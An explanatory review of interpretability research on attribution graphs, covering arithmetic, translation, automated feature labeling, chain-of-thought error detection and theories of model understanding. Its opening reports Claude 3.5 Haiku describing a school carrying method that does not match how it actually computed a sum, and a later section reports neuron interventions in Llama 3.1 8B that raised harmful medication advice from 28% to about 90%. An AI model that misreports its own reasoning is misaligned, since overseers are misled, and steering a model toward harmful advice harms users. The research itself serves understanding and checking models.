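When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone.

They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shapes how it adds separately. The two paths already account for the answer without a carrying step, though an incomplete graph could have missed one. Haiku's explanation is right that it combines the 6 and the 9, but it is still poor evidence of how Haiku found the tens digit. A model's explanation of a couplet or a sentence could be wrong in the same way.

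### The case for recombination

A model has to handle an unlimited variety of sentences with a limited number of components, so components that work in many contexts are useful. This is the main reason to expect the mechanisms found in selected tasks to recur in open-ended text. Induction heads, for example, detect repetition in random tokens as well as in names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also shares parts across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. But the change required six times the features' normal activity.

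They then looked at paragraphs on a wide range of topics and their translations. In Haiku's middle layers, a paragraph and its translation tended to activate many of the same features, and the overlap was greater than in a smaller model. These paragraphs are much closer to ordinary text than a template is. But shared features show only which parts are active, and a part can have a role other than its usual one, as induction heads do in the name task.

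### Labeling graphs automatically

Researchers need graphs of many prompts to learn how parts combine in ordinary text. Sorting the features of one graph by hand can take one or two hours, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B and then group related descriptions.

The researchers tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about U.S. states and half about countries. It found a group for the bridge entity in 97 graphs, and the researchers found suitable features by hand in two of the other three. Setting the activity of these groups to zero made the right answer less probable, and doubling it made the answer more probable.

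This extends the Dallas result from one prompt to a family of prompts. However, all 100 questions have the same two-step structure. GPT-5 mini was also given each prompt and the model's most likely answers, which may have made it more likely to recognize a group for Texas.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The system measures which input words activate each neuron and which answers the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behavior from the description. A description scores well if the predictions correlate with the measurements.

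On eight groups that researchers had already assembled for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, and an expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of effects on the output, the system averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The system had an advantage, because it could keep the best of 20 attempts.

Arora and colleagues also ran a test that the original Dallas experiments lacked. They set one of the automatically found groups, labeled "Dallas Texas", to zero. The probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. The remaining preference for "Austin" could come from a direct association, from Texas neurons in other groups, or from self-repair.

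A second experiment examined open-ended replies to about 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about medication. The researchers traced the neurons active just before the reply, changed one group of them at a time, and had another model judge the replies. With no neurons changed, 28% of the replies to the basic prompt were harmful.

Silencing a group that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Individual words thus seem to push the model toward or away from a harmful reply, as one would expect of a heuristic ensemble. The share of incoherent replies also rose, from 5% to 21% in the first case and to 13% in the second. The tracing stopped where the reply began, so it does not explain how the model composed the advice.

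### A thousand sentences from Wikipedia

Patel and colleagues came closest to sampling ordinary text. They collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had the model predict the next word of each, avoiding common function words such as "the" and words that were very easy to predict. After automatic labeling, a stronger language model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting.

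In one passage, a highway begins to follow "the North", and Gemma 2 2B continues with "Fork". Features related to rivers are active, although the passage never mentions water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it had planned ahead. The river features may instead only promote "Fork" as the next word. They report no intervention that would distinguish these explanations.

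In the other passage, a film won the Academy Award for "Best", and the model continues with "Animated". Separate groups of features represent animation, documentaries and other award categories, so several continuations compete. This resembles the additive recall of facts.

The researchers reviewed only ten of the 1,000 graphs and were looking for surprises, so two in 1,000 is not an estimate of how often Gemma 2 2B uses readable mechanisms. The search still shows how much selection it takes to get from ordinary text to a published example. The automatic labels are also too coarse for some purposes. On arithmetic prompts, they missed known internal structure of the kind needed to distinguish an algorithm from a set of heuristics.

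A more basic reason to think the readable tasks are unrepresentative is that they have a checkable answer, whereas the next word in most sentences may depend on topic, style, grammar and facts together. A model could use clear algorithms wherever one rule determines the answer and combine hundreds of weak cues everywhere else. The circuits found so far would look the same whether or not it did this.

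A fairer test, which none of these studies runs, would select positions in a text at random, use a graph to predict the effect of an intervention at each one, and report every result, including failures.

### Tracing errors in written reasoning

Models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This text is freer than a one-word completion, but researchers can still check whether each step is right. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from summary statistics of the graphs, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

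The experiments used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The table shows how well the classifiers ranked wrong steps above right ones. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
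| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Within a domain, the graphs contain useful information about errors that simpler methods miss. But the classifier is far from reliable enough for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in word problems, it would also have to flag 80% of the right ones.

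The classifiers transfer poorly between domains. Training on arithmetic helped little with word problems, even though these also require arithmetic. A classifier trained on all three domains did well on arithmetic and word problems but scored about 11 points lower on logic than one trained only on logic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns.

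This doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms in each domain. The model could use the same addition features in arithmetic and in word problems while the overall number of active features differs, which would be enough to cause classifier errors. Many errors in word problems may also come from misreading the problem.

Zhao and colleagues corrected a model's error in evaluating 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. When they set a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. The error seems to have come from the feature promoting multiplication at the wrong time, rather than from an inability to add or multiply. They present this as a proof of concept, and it covers only one expression.

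### Many mechanisms in one model

These results may be easier to reconcile if a model works in more than one way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a philosophical case for this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three levels of it: connecting different descriptions of the same thing, representing facts about the world and keeping them up to date, and finding a principle that unites many facts. Their main example of the third level is modular addition on a clock face.

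They argue that these more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorized text and shallow heuristics. They therefore think researchers should ask which mechanisms carry out a given task in a given model, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand or merely imitate. In their view, models differ from human cognition in using such different mechanisms in parallel.

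Beckmann and Queloz recount that OthelloGPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last moves of a game of Othello. The researchers who noticed this hypothesized that simpler heuristics become sufficient when few squares are left. If so, a model can represent the board accurately but not use that representation when a simpler heuristic is enough.

The weakest part of their argument is the step from examples to models in general. They write that circuits found in Anthropic's models confirm that specialized circuits are a "core operating principle" of modern language models. But those circuits come from the same selected cases that Lindsey and colleagues call existence proofs. Such cases can show that these mechanisms occur, but not how much of a model's behavior the mechanisms explain. The claim that several kinds of mechanism coexist needs only a few good examples of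 each.

Parallel mechanisms can complement each other or be alternatives. Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59 are complementary, so they can form a single algorithm. In the Dallas question, the chain through Texas and the direct association with Austin are alternatives, and either might produce the answer alone.
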